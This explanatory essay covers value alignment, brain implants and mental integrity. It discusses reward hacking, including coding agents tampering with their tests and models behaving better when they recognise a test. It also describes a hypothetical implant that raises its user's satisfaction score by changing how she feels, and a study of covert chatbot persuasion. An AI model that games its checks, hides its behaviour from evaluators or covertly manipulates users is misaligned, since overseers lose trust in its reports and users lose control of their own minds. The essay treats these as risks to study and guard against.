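In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the philosopher and computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores a deeper version of this problem by imagining humans who serve ants according to the ants' own standards. Some build bridges and kill anteaters but never study disease, so they can't help when an infection kills the colonies. Others enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms and release them near the ants. When the ants allow only actions they can recognise, the humans can lead infected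 ants away but can't use an antifungal drug. In another version, the humans treat the anthill as sacred and fill other planets with laboratories to protect it, although the ants might have liked to settle those planets.

Conitzer deliberately leaves out enhancement and merging with AI. An enhanced ant might understand infection well enough to ask for the drug, but still not know that an asteroid could hit the Earth. Enhancement would therefore help people direct a superintelligence only if it gave them the concepts needed to understand its options.

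Current AI systems already exploit the gap between a score and the intended task, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding agent may tamper with the tests meant to check its work. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples have been harmless, and that developers can usually fix the goal afterwards.

But even rare cheating becomes likely over many tasks. If an agent had an independent 1% chance of cheating on each task, it would have about an 87% chance of cheating at least once in 200 tasks. Developers might also miss some cheating if models behave better when they recognise a test. However, cheating on a short task doesn't show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, so these cases are weak evidence of what a superintelligence would do with the world.

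### An AI inside the mind

The blog essay *AI Will Not Replace Us. We Will Replace Ourselves* argues that joining an AI to a person would move "the control problem" inside the person rather than end the conflict between them. An AI in someone's mind might start by helping her pursue her goals, then help her choose them, until nobody could separate her judgment from the system's.

Suppose Ruth, the translator, has an implant that helps her plan. In the first year it reminds her of deadlines. Later it chooses which jobs she should take and calms her when a client is rude. Its maker trains it to raise the satisfaction score she gives each evening. The implant can do this by improving her day or by making her feel better about the same day. Changing how she feels may be much easier, and Ruth might not know whether her day had improved, because the device would be changing how she judges it.

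A phone can also change what its owner wants, as Altman noticed when he became addicted to the internet. But Ruth can put her phone in a drawer, and her sister can look at what it shows her. If an implant made Ruth slightly less restless, there would be nothing on a screen for her sister to see. If it detected that she was happiest translating sonnets and suppressed her wish to do anything else, it would bring her closer to the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky describes, even if she was still the same person.

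The maker could tell the AI to do whatever Ruth wants, but would still have to define that by something the device could measure, such as her choices, her ratings or a pattern of brain activity linked to satisfaction. Each of these is a proxy for what she wants, and a device that can write to her brain can alter all of them. Merging with an AI therefore does not solve the alignment problem, and it makes failures harder for other people to notice.

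The risk depends on what the implant can do. Noland Arbaugh's implant reads his intention to move a cursor, so it can't calm him or make him like a new hobby. A device that does change mood could record every adjustment for an independent doctor to inspect. Ruth could also switch the device off for a few weeks each year and then compare herself with the list she made at the start. This comparison would be much less useful if she couldn't work or think clearly without the device.

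### An obedient AI and editable desires

An AI that sincerely tried to give people what they wanted could still go wrong if it could change their wants. Suppose Ruth wants ten things, has six of them, and asks an AI to raise the share of her wants that are satisfied. One of the other four is to write a novel, which would take three years. The AI could help her write it and achieve the rest, or it could remove all four wants in an afternoon. Both would raise the share from 60% to 100%, but removing the wants would be easier.

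The simplest fix is to judge every future by the desires Ruth has now. She wants to write a novel, so a future in which she hasn't written it and no longer wants to would score badly. This rule would still allow changes she wants. If she smokes and wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, removing the craving would satisfy a desire she already has.

That rule would stop the AI from editing Ruth's desires for its own convenience, but people could still ask for edits. So far, human values have had a fairly stable genetic part and a cultural part that usually changes slowly. Advanced AI could make both easy to change through gene editing, implants, persuasive media, and drugs that strengthen or weaken a particular desire. If an AI always served people's current wants, it would help them make each change and then serve the new wants.

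One generation might remove the urge to hurt people, which hardly anyone would miss. The next might remove grief, and a later one might remove boredom because it makes long work or space travel unpleasant. A majority could support every step, and people could still end up with values that the first generation would have completely rejected. Forethought warns that people could also engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre lives. Either outcome could happen without any AI disobeying anyone, and the people who resulted would probably not object.

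A superintelligence would presumably foresee this, and if people alive today didn't want it to happen, an AI that served them well would warn them and help prevent it. But after those people died, it would have to uphold their wishes against those of everyone then alive. People today would object if an AI enforced the values of 1700, and later generations might feel the same about the values of 2026.

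Some people would accept that and make humanity's basic values permanent as soon as possible. They argue that new facts should change what people want as a means to something else, but give no reason to change what people want for its own sake. For example, a man who stops despising foreigners after meeting some may have cared about people all along and been wrong about who deserved his concern. But few people could say which of their own wants are basic, so this plan might preserve a prejudice by mistake.

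A better compromise would protect a few general traits and leave the rest open. Sympathy, boredom and consciousness, which Yudkowsky discusses, are reasonable candidates. People could still change their tastes and customs, but any edit that weakened a protected trait would have to be slow, reversible and open to review by people who hadn't had it. Different communities could also change in different directions, so that a trait lost in one might survive in another, though this would protect little if every community bought the same popular edits.

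### Changing minds without an implant

AI can already change some of what people think and do without touching their brains. Chatbots can shift people's political opinions. Recommendation systems can influence people even though nobody designed them to persuade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that these systems often rank posts and videos by how much users engage with them, which contributes to misinformation, addiction and polarisation.

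Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a slower and more secretive method in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). In their experiment with 3,160 participants, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21 points.

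Hidden persuasion would be harder to guard against. Suppose a chatbot subtly argued against a user's views on economic policy whenever the subject came up. She might never realise that it was trying to change her mind, so she would have no reason to look for counterarguments.

An opinion about economic policy is probably easier to change than a desire or attachment, such as the enjoyment of music or love for a child. But an AI adviser could influence someone over a lifetime, and an implant could act without waiting for a subject to come up in conversation. Researchers could study the slower effects by following people who use an AI adviser for several years, and comparing their aims with those they wrote down at the start and with those of similar people who had no adviser.

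### Rules on mental privacy and integrity

Lawmakers have begun to protect mental privacy, which is control over who can learn about a person's mind from brain data. Fewer laws protect mental integrity, which is freedom from unwanted interference with the mind itself. Ruth would need both, because a company could keep her data secret and still use it to change her mood.

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It treats the human mind as inviolable and covers mental privacy and integrity. It advises against non-therapeutic use in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns about employers using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. It also calls for explicit consent and better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It has no legal force until governments turn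 it into law.

Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws cover. These laws would help if Ruth's supplier wanted to sell her recordings, but they do much less to regulate what an implant may do to her.

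The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Its introductory text mentions machine-brain interfaces as one technology that could make such manipulation easier. A device that secretly made Ruth spend her savings would probably break this rule, but one that openly offered to make her content with less might not, since she would have agreed to it and might never report any harm.

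Regulators could partly close that gap by treating changes to a person's desires differently from other upgrades. They could require a waiting period, an adviser independent of the supplier, and a trial that ends automatically unless the person renews it after a break from the device. They could also forbid suppliers from training an implant on its user's satisfaction if the implant can alter that satisfaction directly.
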